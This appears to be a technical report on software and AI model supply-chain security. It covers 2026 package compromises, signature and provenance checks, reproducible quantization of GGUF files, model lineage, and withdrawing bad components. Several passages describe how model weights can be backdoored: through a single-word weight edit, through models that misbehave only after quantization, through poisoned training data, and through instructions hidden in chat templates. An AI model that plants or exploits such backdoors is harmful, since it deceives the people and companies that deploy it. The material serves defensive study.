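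LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malware, so a check of the signer's identity would have passed. But the container image's build record named the lookalike repository, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*. A program that compared the two names exactly would have caught the extra hyphen, which a person might overlook. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* lists building from an unofficial copy of the code as a threat and recommends comparing the build record with the expected source.

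The malicious version stayed on PyPI for 1 hour 44 minutes, and the container images were available for about two and a half hours. A 24-hour delay on new releases would have stopped both. LiteLLM has since replaced its stored image-signing key with short-lived keys. That reduces the risk of key theft, but it would not have stopped this attack, because the attacker controlled the pipeline authorized to sign.

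### When the malicious code is in the real repository

TanStack's main branch and the genuine LiteLLM repository did not contain the malware. In other attacks in 2026, the malicious code was in the project's own repository.

On 1 June, an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to publish at least 32 malicious packages. Unit 42 reports that the attacker bypassed code review by pushing changes outside the normal history of Red Hat's repositories, then triggered the usual build workflows. The packages had valid build records.

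On 4 August, an attacker took over the account behind keyv, a JavaScript storage library with roughly 127 million downloads a week. SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* describes how the attacker pushed malicious code straight to the main branch and made a release. The build record was again valid. OSV's notice for this release, *MAL-2026-11524* (2026), explains that provenance attests to the integrity of the build, not of the source.

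A smaller attack on 9 September followed the same pattern. Someone with access to a maintainer's account altered the release workflow of the dforge-mcp package so that it could publish without supervision. The malicious version was the newest for about 35 minutes. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, no advisory had appeared in OSV or GitHub's database when researchers published their report on 20 September. An operator who relied on advisories and valid build records would have had no warning for at least 11 days.

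### Which rule would have caught which attack

The table applies five possible admission rules to three of these attacks.

| Rule | TanStack | LiteLLM container image | keyv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any valid attestation | No | No | No |
| Require the exact expected source | No, the record named the right repository and workflow | Yes, the record named a lookalike | No, the source was the real repository |
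| Require a level 3 build | Yes | No, the attacker changed the instructions, not the platform | No |
| Require evidence of source review | No, the malware never entered the main branch | Possibly, if the rule covers the release pipeline too | Yes, if two people must approve each change |
| Compare with an independent rebuild | Yes | Yes | No, the rebuild would also contain the malware |

No single rule catches all three attacks, and a rule that accepts any valid attestation catches none of them. It still blocks someone who steals a password and uploads a file without using the build system, provided the package normally has attestations.

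Requiring the exact source is the easiest of the other rules to apply. The company records the expected repository, workflow and branch once for each package, and a program compares them with every new release. The branch can matter as much as the repository. In the Red Hat attack, a rule that accepted only builds from the main branch might have rejected the malicious packages, because the attacker's changes were outside the normal history.

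Level 3 gets a "yes" in the TanStack column because the attack on TanStack's cache would have failed on a level 3 platform. A company that refused anything below level 3 would also have been safe, but only because it would have refused every TanStack release, including the legitimate ones. npm's built-in records reach only level 2, so this rule would exclude most of the registry. The rule is more realistic for a few components with access to customer data or passwords.

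Source review is similarly hard to require, because many open-source packages have only one active maintainer. It would also have been a weak defence in the LiteLLM case, because the attacker held three people's tokens and could have proposed a change from one account and approved it from another. A record that the usual protection on the release branch had lapsed might have exposed the attack.

### When a repository name changes hands

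A rule that compares repository names is reliable only if a name always refers to the same project. In October 2026, researchers at Bloom Security showed that this condition had failed inside npm.

With Trusted Publishing, a maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository may publish a package. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) explains that npm stored only the repository's name. If the maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, the old name could become free. Anyone could then register it, add a workflow file with the right filename, and publish new versions of the package. GitHub gives each repository a permanent number and includes it in the identity token, but npm did not check the number.

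Bloom found more than 1,500 exposed packages with over a million combined downloads a month. It tested the attack on its own package, and a release published this way also gets a valid build record. Nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw, but Bloom caught a customer's AI agent trying to install one of the exposed packages (Adebayo, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*).

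GitHub, which owns npm, received the report on 6 June and announced a fix on 2 October. A new configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer uses it, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub has not said whether it applied this to configurations that had published a release before the change.

Help Net Security advises users to check that the build record names the repository the project should come from. This check works only if the user knows the project's current repository. For example, if a project moved from repository A to repository B last year and an attacker has since registered the name A, a company that still expects A would accept the attacker's release and reject the genuine one. The company should compare the repository's permanent number if the build record includes it, and otherwise confirm the project's current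 address whenever it updates the rule.

### How much a valid signature lowers the risk

A rough calculation shows how much a valid signature should change the company's opinion of a release. The inputs here are assumptions, not measurements. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 releases is malicious, and that 90% of honest releases and 30% of malicious ones have valid signatures. Out of ten million releases, the numbers would be:

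| | Validly signed | Not validly signed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 8,999,100 | 999,900 | 9,999,000 |
| Malicious per 10,000 | 0.33 | 7.0 | 1 |

A valid signature cuts the risk from 1 in 10,000 to about 0.33 in 10,000, while a missing signature raises it to about 7 in 10,000. Even so, if an operator blocks all unsigned releases, more than 99.9% of the blocked releases will be harmless.

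The 30% is the most uncertain input because it depends on what attackers do. The next table varies it and keeps the other assumptions fixed.

| Share of malicious releases with valid signatures | Risk if signed, per 10,000 | Risk if unsigned, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 9.9 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 9.0 |
| 30% | 0.33 | 7.0 |
| 60% | 0.67 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 99% | 1.1 | 0.1 |

If attackers rarely get valid signatures, a signature is strong evidence that a release is honest. If 90% of malicious releases have valid signatures, the same share as honest releases, a signature is worthless as evidence. Above 90%, a signed release is more likely to be malicious than an unsigned one, and at 99% it is about eleven times as likely.

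The real share has probably risen. As more publishers let a build workflow upload their releases, attackers have more reason to hijack the workflow, and a hijacked workflow signs the malicious releases automatically. Counting releases may also understate the harm. TanStack and keyv are far more popular than the average package, so a company is more likely to install one of their malicious releases.

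How much a missing signature raises the risk that a release is malicious depends mainly on how many honest publishers sign. If only 10% of honest releases have signatures, which is closer to current practice on PyPI, and 3% of malicious ones do, a valid signature still cuts the risk to 0.3 in 10,000, but a missing one raises it only to 1.08 in 10,000. If a project instead signs 99.9% of its honest releases, and 30% of malicious releases have signatures, as originally assumed, an unsigned release has a 6.5% chance of being malicious. This difference supports the earlier rule of quarantining an unsigned release when the publisher normally signs.

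These figures apply to a rule that accepts any valid signature. A rule that also checks the source, workflow and branch would lower the share of malicious releases that pass, but it would also reject some legitimate releases, for example after a project moves to a new repository.

### Evidence the company can check again

All the signed claims discussed so far depend on trusting whoever made them. Some other evidence is stronger because the company can check it without trusting the publisher's claims.

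A simple check is to compare each release with the previous one. In the Red Hat malware sample that Unit 42 examined, a file of about 200 KB had grown to 4.29 MB. A program can flag such a change before anything runs, although a careful attacker could keep the malicious code small. In the dforge-mcp release, for example, the malicious code was a single line in a 99 KB file.

An *independent rebuild* tests the build record more directly. Another party builds the published source code on its own machines and compares the result with the publisher's file. This works best if the build is *reproducible*, meaning that the same source and tools always produce the same bytes. Many builds are not reproducible, often because they insert the current time or store files in a varying order, and a different digest then proves little.

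A rebuild would have exposed the compromised LiteLLM release if the build was reproducible. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, a report in a German trade magazine, says that the official GitHub source for version 1.107.0 did not contain the malware. A clean build from that source would therefore have differed from the published package. The rebuilder must fetch the source from the expected repository, not from the one named in the build record, or it would rebuild the attacker's copy.

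The company can also install the rebuilt package instead of comparing it with the original. SLSA points out that this protects users even if the publisher's build system is compromised, because the rebuilder does not share that system's caches or credentials. The company then has to trust the rebuilder, and new releases arrive later. If the company already holds releases for 24 hours, much of the rebuilding can happen during that time. Model weights are harder to rebuild because repeating the training gives different numbers, although a company can sometimes repeat a later step, such as compressing the weights.

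Rechecking all the evidence for thousands of packages takes a lot of work. SLSA allows a trusted verifier to examine the evidence once and publish a signed summary, which other companies can check quickly, but those companies are again relying on somebody else's claim. A company might use summaries for ordinary packages and repeat the checks itself for the few that handle passwords or customer data.

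A rebuild shows that a file matches its source code, but not that the source code is free of mistakes. *Formal verification* can rule out some mistakes by proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. It used to take years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published with the verification company Theorem, reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

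Claude started from the libraries' *fuzz tests*, which run a program on many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. It turned each test into a precise statement and proved that the tested code would not crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of those inputs. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test calls into a library. Claude also found and repaired bugs that tests had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory.

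A separate program, Rocq, checked every proof. The company could run the same check itself, so it would not have to trust Claude's or Anthropic's reasoning. It would still have to trust Rocq and confirm that the proved statement describes the property it cares about and that the proof concerns the exact file it will run.

The last condition is currently a serious limit. The proofs apply to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that few AI servers use, running in a simplified model of Linux. A company with other processors would need new proofs for its own compiled files. The proofs address accidental flaws, such as the video decoder memory error behind the vLLM attack. They do not rule out deliberate malware, since a program can steal passwords without making a memory error.

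## Tracing where model weights came from

A company that doubts a software package can often rebuild it from its source code. Model weights have no source code, so the company has to find out which models and datasets they came from and who changed them.

### Lineage as a graph

Suppose the model for the customer-service assistant began as a base model trained by a laboratory. A university fine-tuned it on support conversations, a hobbyist merged the result with another fine-tuned model, and someone else compressed the merged model to run on cheaper hardware. The company downloads only the compressed file.

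Cesarano and Monperrus describe such a history as a *lineage graph*, in which the points are models and datasets and the arrows are the steps that turn one into another. A chain would not be enough, because a merged model has at least two parents and one dataset can feed many models.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Can an outsider repeat it to the same bytes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Datasets, code, settings | Base model | Not in practice |
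| Fine-tuning | A model and a smaller dataset | Changed weights or an adapter | Not in practice |
| Merging | Two or more models and a mixing recipe | Combined weights | In principle, with the exact recipe and software |
| Conversion | Weights in one file format | Nearly or exactly the same weights in another | Yes, with the right converter version |
| Quantization | Full-precision weights and compression settings | Smaller, less exact weights | Yes, if every setting is known |

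An outsider who can repeat a step can check it without trusting the person who carried it out.

### Why a signature does not cover a quantized copy

*Quantization* stores each weight with fewer bits, for example about 4 instead of 16. This shrinks a model with 7 billion weights from about 14 GB to 4 or 5 GB. Volunteers publish many quantized copies in the GGUF format, often of models that somebody else trained.

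If the laboratory signed its original weights, the signature covers the digests of those files. A quantized copy has different bytes, so its digest does not match. The mismatch would look the same whether the converter worked honestly or planted a backdoor.

The converter could sign the copy too. That would prove who made it, but a dishonest converter can sign a tampered copy. To check the conversion, somebody has to quantize the signed original again and compare the result with the published copy. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, measured how often outsiders have enough information to do this.

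### The study of 198 GGUF repositories

llama.cpp, the usual program for making GGUF files, divides the weights into small blocks and stores a short code for each weight and a shared scale for each block. Multiplying the code by the scale gives approximately the original weight. For many formats, the program searches for the scale that causes the least error. Publishers often guide this search with an *importance matrix*, a file of statistics from running the model on sample text.

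In August 2026, Liu and Tsai took the 200 GGUF repositories with the most downloads on Hugging Face over the previous 30 days. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. From each they chose one typical file and read its header. They then checked whether an outsider could obtain or look up four things:

- the full-precision source weights
- the version of the quantization program
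- the importance matrix, if the publisher used one
- the build environment, such as the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings

None of the 198 repositories passed. Of these, 148 lacked only the record of the program version and build environment. The other 50 also lacked the source weights or the importance matrix. A scan of the 198 model cards found that 19 named the llama.cpp version, but none named the compiler, processor type or arithmetic setting used for the quantization.

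The result of 0 out of 198 measures documentation, so it does not show that anyone tampered with the files or that they can't be rebuilt. GGUF has no standard field for the build environment, so no publisher could have passed by filling in the file's metadata. An outsider can still try to rebuild a file by guessing the environment and checking whether the output matches. Liu and Tsai found that this works for at least three of the 198 files, but nobody has tried it on the whole sample.

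### Rebuilding seven of eight files

To find out what was missing, Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild a 4-bit and an 8-bit file from each of four repositories of Qwen models. All four repositories came from one publisher, who supplies the source weights and importance matrices and names the llama.cpp version. Liu and Tsai compared only the weight data, because llama.cpp writes local file paths into the metadata.

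With only the information on the model cards, they could rebuild one of the eight files. The cards omitted two settings:

- **The precision of each table of weights.** The label "Q4_K_M" suggests a standard 4-bit recipe, but for some models the publisher had kept certain tables at higher precision. A verifier can copy these choices from the published file's header.
- **Floating-point contraction.** A compiler can turn a × b + c into one operation that rounds once, or into two operations that each round. The results can differ slightly, which sometimes leads the program to choose another scale and store different codes.

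With both settings supplied, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on an x86 processor, and five matched on an ARM processor. Two of the three ARM mismatches differed only in how the processors stored blocks of zeros, which did not change any weight's value. The file that failed on both processors came from an older llama.cpp version that adapts its code to the machine that compiles it, and the six configurations tested all failed to reproduce it.

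These repositories are unusually well documented, so seven out of eight is not an estimate for GGUF files in general. The method also worked on both files tested from an IBM Granite model, though the same publisher had quantized that model.

Publishers who use an importance matrix need to release the matrix itself. Liu and Tsai tried to recompute one from the same model and sample text, and none of its 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was about 0.006%, but using the recomputed matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tables of weights.

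New files could be much easier to check if they were made with floating-point contraction switched off. When Liu and Tsai did this, files in all four formats they tested came out identical on both types of processor. The change had no measurable effect on how well a small model predicted text. llama.cpp did not switch contraction off by default, and a proposal to do so was still open in September 2026.

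Liu and Tsai also propose that converters sign a list of everything they used, including the digest of the source weights, the importance matrix and the build environment. Others could then repeat the conversion independently and publish the results in a public log. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that existing frameworks such as SLSA cannot represent model lineage, which involves several parents and organisations. Liu and Tsai are more optimistic about quantization alone, because SLSA has general fields that could hold the missing settings if somebody made them mandatory.

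### Why a near match is not enough

A company that can't reproduce the build environment could accept a copy that differs only slightly from its own rebuild, but this can let edits to the weights go unnoticed. Liu and Tsai tested this approach on a model with 1.5 billion weights. Honest builds on different machines changed about 0.2% of the weights. A verifier who allowed for the range of honest differences they measured would also miss up to about two million small, randomly placed edits.

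A targeted attack needed to change far fewer weights. Liu and Tsai slightly changed the weights for a single word, which made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their three statistical tests detected the change, and only a check for an exact match would have.

Checking a random sample of blocks is also a poor substitute. If an attacker has altered m of a model's N blocks and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one altered block is:

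P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks from N. A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks. If the attacker altered 100 of them, the verifier would need to check about 810,000 blocks for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered block. If the attacker altered only one, the verifier would need to check 95% of the model for the same chance.

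### Attacks that an exact rebuild misses

Even an exact rebuild shows only that the converter used the stated inputs and followed the stated steps. It cannot detect harmful inputs.

The most serious case is a malicious original model. Liu and Tsai cite research on models that behave normally at full precision and misbehave only after quantization. An honest converter and an honest rebuilder would both produce the same harmful file from such a model. Several research groups have demonstrated these attacks, though Liu and Tsai did not get a working one when they ran the published code on a small model.

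The converter may also supply some of the inputs. A rebuild confirms which importance matrix the converter used, but not that the matrix was harmless. The chat template is another risk, because a rebuilder who copies it from the published GGUF file also copies any instruction hidden in it. The company should compare the template with the original developer's.

Many converters first convert the developer's weights to a 16-bit file, then quantize that file. Rebuilding from the same 16-bit file checks only the quantization, so it would miss any changes an attacker made to the weights during the first conversion. Liu and Tsai repeated that conversion for one repository and got exactly the published file.

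### Why nobody can simply repeat the training

Training is much harder to repeat exactly than quantization. Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of additions can change the total. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU splits a sum among thousands of parallel calculations and may combine their results in a different order each time. Each training step starts from the result of the last, so these differences grow over thousands of steps until two runs of the same training have visibly different weights.

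A developer can reduce the variation by fixing the order of calculations and using identical hardware and software. An outsider would still need the full training data, the exact code and enough money to repeat the whole run. In practice, nobody can check a large model by retraining it and comparing digests. The alternatives are to have someone trustworthy record the training as it happens, or to repeat only small parts of it.

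### Records signed by the training platform

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform built at Ghent University that acts as a neutral observer. A developer submits a dataset, a model and the training settings, and the platform trains the model. It then computes digests of the inputs and results, records the software environment, and signs an inventory in CycloneDX format. Anyone with the platform's public key can check the inventory and compare the digests with the files.

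This record comes from the system that ran the training, whereas a model card contains whatever its author chose to write. The record is trustworthy only if the developer cannot interfere with that system. AIBoMGen doesn't let developers run their own code, because malicious code could falsify the record.

That restriction rules out most current AI development. The prototype supports only approved TensorFlow jobs that classify items or predict numbers from tables and images, so it could not have trained the company's language model. Users must also trust whoever runs the platform. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service.

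### Hardware attestation

Special hardware can reduce the need to trust the platform's operator. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a computer whose memory the machine's administrator cannot read or change. The hardware signs a measurement of the software it loads. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a verifier can combine reports from an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU to confirm which software is running before trusting it.

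Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, use this hardware to record how a generative model came about. Their system supports training, fine-tuning, quantization and evaluation, and works as follows:

1. A program inside the protected area reads the model and data and computes their digests.
2. It performs the requested step, using a GPU that is also in protected mode.
3. It computes digests of the results and collects the GPU's signed report.
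4. The Intel processor signs a statement that ties all of these together.

Training programs read large datasets from ordinary disks in random order, and someone could alter the data between reads. PAL\*M therefore adds each record to a running digest as the program reads it, using an order-independent method, as Sentry does. The developer does not have to reveal the data or the model to the verifier. On an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100 GPU, PAL\*M added less than 11% overhead to common operations.

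Such a statement could help with quantization where an exact rebuild is impossible. For training, it could show that particular weights came from a particular dataset and program. The verifier still has to trust Intel and NVIDIA. Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude physical attacks on the machine and *side-channel attacks*, which infer secrets from clues such as timing. These exclusions matter if the developer owns the machine and has a motive to cheat.

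Older GPUs have no protected mode, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) notes that training a large model entirely on a protected processor is often impractical. It proposes letting an ordinary GPU do the heavy calculations while a protected processor repeats a random sample of them.

### Replaying parts of a training run

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, apply random checking to the whole training run. The developer's system keeps a signed log of every training step, with short fingerprints of the weights and data before and after it. It then replays randomly chosen steps to see whether each gives the recorded result. This works because a single step can be repeatable when its exact inputs and software are saved, even if the whole run is not.

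If the system replays 1% of the steps, it has a 99% chance of missing a single false step but only about a 5% chance of missing all of 300 false steps. The fingerprints also make it hard to change the weights between logged steps. Liu and Sharma tested the method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In a reference run with a model of about 2 billion parameters, training took at most 19% longer.

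The practical version depends on a program that runs on the developer's own machine and that the developer cannot forge. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption. The method is promising for models whose developers adopt it from the start, but it cannot produce a log for a model that already exists.

### How much lineage is missing on Hugging Face

Most models on Hugging Face have no such evidence, and many do not even name the models they were derived from. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined the metadata of 1.92 million models in August 2025 and found that only 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named a training dataset. Some of the models that named no base model may be base models themselves. But in a survey for *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), 40.0% of people who publish models and 45.3% of people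 who use them called undocumented base models an obstacle to tracing lineage.

Where publishers do name a base model, the name may be wrong or ambiguous. In *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, Stalnaker studied 760,460 models from July 2024. In 16,477 cases, the publisher gave the base model's name without its owner. For example, "roberta-base" usually means Facebook's model, but 39 other models had the same name. For another 675 models, the publisher listed the model itself as its base. Stalnaker points out that a model with a wrong base name still works normally, so nobody notices the mistake, whereas a wrong package name usually stops software from installing.

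The recorded chains were long, averaging 6.2 models. In more than four fifths of them, the owner of the last model owned none of the earlier ones. A company that wants to fill a gap in a chain may therefore have to ask several model owners it doesn't know.

Correctly identifying a model's base model reveals only part of its lineage, because developers also use other models to write, filter and grade training data. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) describes an AI system that traces these links through papers, model cards and code. The system found 1,060 dependencies for four well-documented model releases, in chains of up to eight links. The models' developers didn't know about some of these dependencies. The system finds only dependencies that somebody has published, so the true number is probably higher.

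Some of these chains end at models that outsiders cannot inspect. *Model Maps* (2026) found that nearly all the models it examined, including open ones, depended partly on closed models.

### Testing a claimed base model

The company can test some lineage claims by comparing weights. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that downloads a small sample of a model's weights and compares it with samples from 37 known base models. This comparison works because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B had a similarity score of 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. In a test on 15 real models, the tool correctly identified the parent of all 13 models whose parent was among the candidates, and it made no false matches.

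The tool can also estimate the recipe of a merged model. Most merging methods roughly take a weighted average of the parents' weights:

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₙxₙ, with α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ = 1

Here y is the sample from the merged model, each x is the sample from a parent, and each α is that parent's share. The tool finds the shares that fit best. For one merge with a published recipe, its estimates were within 0.011 of the true shares.

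The benchmark is small, and a determined attacker may be able to disguise a model's origin. The tool also cannot detect *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers, because this copies no weights. A high score shows that a model resembles its claimed parent, but someone could still have tampered with it. For example, the single-word edit by Liu and Tsai would hardly affect the score.

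### When an account name changes hands

A correct base model name can still lead to the wrong files. Unit 42 found that after a Hugging Face user or organisation deleted its account, anyone could register the same account name. An attacker could then upload a malicious model under the old model's full name, and programs that fetched the old model by name would download the malicious one.

The danger is harder to notice if the original owner had moved the model to another account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so those requests keep working after the old account disappears. If an attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and users receive the attacker's model without any interruption.

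Unit 42 demonstrated the attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both services still offered models from deleted accounts. Unit 42 registered the abandoned names, uploaded models with hidden code, and gained access to the machines that ran them. It also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose names an attacker could claim. After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models without an owner and blocking their deployment.

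Hugging Face apps have had a similar problem. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) found nine websites that displayed deleted apps whose addresses an attacker could take over.

Pinning a commit protects against this attack, because the attacker's new repository will not contain the old commit. The company can also keep its own scanned copy of the model, which stays available if the original owner deletes the account.

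### What to do when lineage is missing

If the converter is unknown, the best solution is usually to obtain the original weights and quantize them in-house. The company downloads a pinned version from the developer, verifies the signature if there is one, and takes the chat template from the same place. It then runs llama.cpp with floating-point contraction switched off, records the version and settings, and signs the result with its own key. This requires a larger download and some computing time, but the company no longer has to trust the converter. It should test the new copy before using it, because the quantization settings it chose can reduce the model's quality.

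Converting the weights in-house doesn't help if the original weights are unavailable or if the uncertainty is about an earlier step. In the example at the start of this section, the company could quantize the hobbyist's merged model itself but would still be relying on the hobbyist's merge. If the parent models and the recipe are public, it could repeat the merge too, but it would still have to trust the university's fine-tuning.

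The company can also restrict what a poorly documented model may do. It might let the model draft internal summaries that employees check, but give it no access to customer data, passwords or the network. A backdoor could still make the model produce bad text, but it would have less opportunity to cause harm. The company should record this restricted use as an exception.

Quarantine is appropriate if the publisher can probably supply the missing information, such as the exact version of the base model. The company should refuse the model if the evidence contradicts the publisher's claims, for example if the weights don't resemble those of the stated base model. It should also refuse a model of unknown origin for any job that needs broad access to the company's systems.

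### Backdoors in the training data

Complete and accurate lineage does not rule out a backdoor in the training data. Suppose a laboratory trains a model on protected hardware and publishes signed digests of every dataset, but an attacker slipped a few hundred poisoned documents into one dataset before training began. Every digest and signature would be correct, and the records would prove that the model was trained on exactly that dataset, including the poisoned documents.

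Training sets are too large for people to read, and poisoned documents can look ordinary, so inspecting the data may not reveal an attack. A dataset generated by another model can also pass on that model's faults.

Knowing a model's lineage makes some backdoor tests possible. Khilar's method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's, so it works only if the company knows and trusts the base model.

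Lineage records also help after somebody discovers a problem. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, from which many other models derive. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, nobody could list all the affected models. A company with complete lineage records could at least have searched them for LAION-5B and found which of its own models to withdraw.

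## Making sure the component can be withdrawn

Lineage records and inventories help the company identify what to withdraw after a component turns out to be malicious, but the company also needs a way to withdraw it. Without one, admission is irreversible, and the company decides whether to admit a component when it knows least about it. The admission check should therefore test whether each component can be withdrawn and quarantine any that can't.

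Some components are much harder to remove than to install. If every request from the customer-service assistant passes through LiteLLM, removing LiteLLM stops the assistant unless something else can take over. The company is better off discovering this before admission, while it can still refuse the component.

### The five parts of a revocation path

A revocation path has five parts, and the company can test each one without waiting for an attack.

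| Part | What the company needs | Test before admission |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted notice | A source outside the publisher's control that reports bad releases | Add the name and version of a known malicious release to a test inventory, and time the alert |
| Lookup | A record of every place where the component runs or is stored | Look up a component already in use, then inspect a sample of machines by hand |
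| Block on new use | A rule that rejects the component's digest | Block a harmless file, then try to load it from the registry, the internal mirror and a local cache |
| Tested replacement | An earlier version or an alternative, stored on the company's own systems | Switch a test system to it with the public registry disconnected |
| Rotation of secrets | A list of every password, key and token the component could reach | Replace a set of them and confirm that the old ones no longer work |

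The withdrawal notice should not depend on the publisher, because an attacker who can publish in its name may control its other accounts too. After the malicious LiteLLM release of March 2026, the owner's account closed the public warning on GitHub as "not planned" and hundreds of bots flooded the discussion, according to FutureSearch (2026), the company that first reported the release to PyPI. Registries and open databases such as OSV are safer sources. A feed of CVE numbers is not enough, since Voss describes an account takeover in which scanners that relied on CVEs had nothing to match for 88 minutes.

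An attacker could also send a false notice to make the company shut down its assistant or install a malicious "fix". One credible notice should be enough to block new installations, because a block is easy to undo. The company can wait for a second source before deleting anything.

The lookup has to cover servers, developers' laptops, internal mirrors and automated builds. Builds are the hardest to check, because the machine that runs a build is often deleted minutes later, leaving only a log. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) includes scripts that search GitHub and GitLab build logs for the two malicious March versions, but these only help a company that has kept its logs.

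Blocking a bad component prevents a cleaned system from fetching it again. In October 2026, the malicious LiteLLM package was removed from PyPI at 13:23 UTC, but container tags such as `latest` served the bad build until 14:20, Help Net Security reports. During those 57 minutes, a company could have removed the Python package, restarted a container and been infected again.

The simplest replacement is usually the version the company ran before. It must still work with the current data and settings, and it must not have an unresolved critical advisory. Three days after the March attack, LiteLLM published digests for its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6, which it had checked for traces of the malware and compared with the source code. A company that had kept its previous version and recorded its digest could have switched back on the first day.

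Rotation means issuing a new secret and disabling the old one. People sometimes do only half of this, or skip it, as LiteLLM did with the leaked master key that led to its October release. The list of secrets to rotate should include every secret the component's process can read, even those the component never needs. Removing access to the unneeded ones before admission leaves fewer secrets to replace later.

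### How long a bad release stays in use

The time during which a company runs a bad release has three components:

exposure = notice delay + polling interval + removal time

The notice delay is the time from the upload to the first trustworthy warning. The polling interval is the time between the company's checks for new warnings. The removal time is the time it takes to find the component, remove it and start the replacement.

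The October LiteLLM release was on PyPI for 104 minutes. The table is based on three assumptions: the company installed the release as soon as it appeared, received notice when it was removed from PyPI, and took 45 minutes to remove it from its own systems. A company should replace the 45 minutes with the time from its own drill.

| | Hourly polling | Daily polling |
|---|---|---|
| Notice delay | 104 min | 104 min |
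| Polling interval | 60 min | 1,440 min |
| Removal time | 45 min | 45 min |
| Exposure | 209 min (3 h 29 min) | 1,589 min (26 h 29 min) |

These totals assume the worst case, in which the notice appears just after a check. The average wait is half the interval, which gives totals of 179 and 869 minutes.

Polling hourly instead of daily cuts the worst-case exposure by 23 hours. Polling every five minutes cuts only another 55 minutes, and almost all of the remaining 154 minutes are then notice delay and removal time. At that point, a faster removal drill helps more than faster polling. A 24-hour minimum release age would have prevented the exposure entirely.

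The formula measures how long the software runs, not how long the company's stolen keys remain usable. According to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), the October attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours. If that time is counted from the upload, a company with hourly polling would have had about an hour after removing the software to replace its keys before the testing began. With daily polling, it would have removed the software about 22 hours after the testing began.

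The length of a notice delay can also be hard to establish afterwards. LiteLLM says its malicious March versions were live for about 40 minutes, but PyPI measured 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. A company searching its logs should use the longest plausible window. LiteLLM's advice to users covers installations up to 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the upload.

### What each mechanism reaches

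Publishers, registries and operators have several ways to withdraw a component. Most of them take effect only when somebody installs, updates or deploys something.

| Mechanism | What it withdraws | Effect on copies already installed |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate revocation list | A signing certificate | None, unless a program checks the signature again |
| The Update Framework | A key or a listed release | An automatic updater can replace them |
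| Digest blocklist | One exact file | None until the next check at loading or deployment |
| AWS Signer | One signature, or all signatures from a profile after a chosen time | None until the next deployment |
| Registry yanking | A release, for most new installations | None |
| Registry quarantine | Downloads, until staff decide | None |
| Registry deletion | Downloads, permanently | None |

#### Certificate revocation

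A certificate authority can publish a signed *certificate revocation list* (CRL) of certificates it no longer vouches for. A verifier downloads the list and rejects signatures that depend on those certificates. A verifier with an old copy will keep accepting a revoked certificate until it fetches a new list. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets the verifier check a single certificate instead. The check needs a connection, though, and many programs accept the certificate if no response arrives.

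Revoking a certificate can also withdraw too much. A publisher may have signed a hundred good releases with the same certificate before a thief used it to sign a bad one. Unless trusted timestamps separate the earlier signatures from the later ones, the verifier has to reject them all.

#### The Update Framework

*The Update Framework* (TUF) is a design for update systems that can recover after an attacker steals some of their keys. The publisher provides four kinds of small signed file, known as metadata, and the updater reads them in this order:

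1. The *root* file lists the keys that the updater should trust. A new root file needs enough signatures from the previous root keys.
2. The *timestamp* file identifies the current snapshot and expires soon.
3. The *snapshot* file gives the current version of the lists of releases.
4. The *targets* file lists each release with its size and digest.

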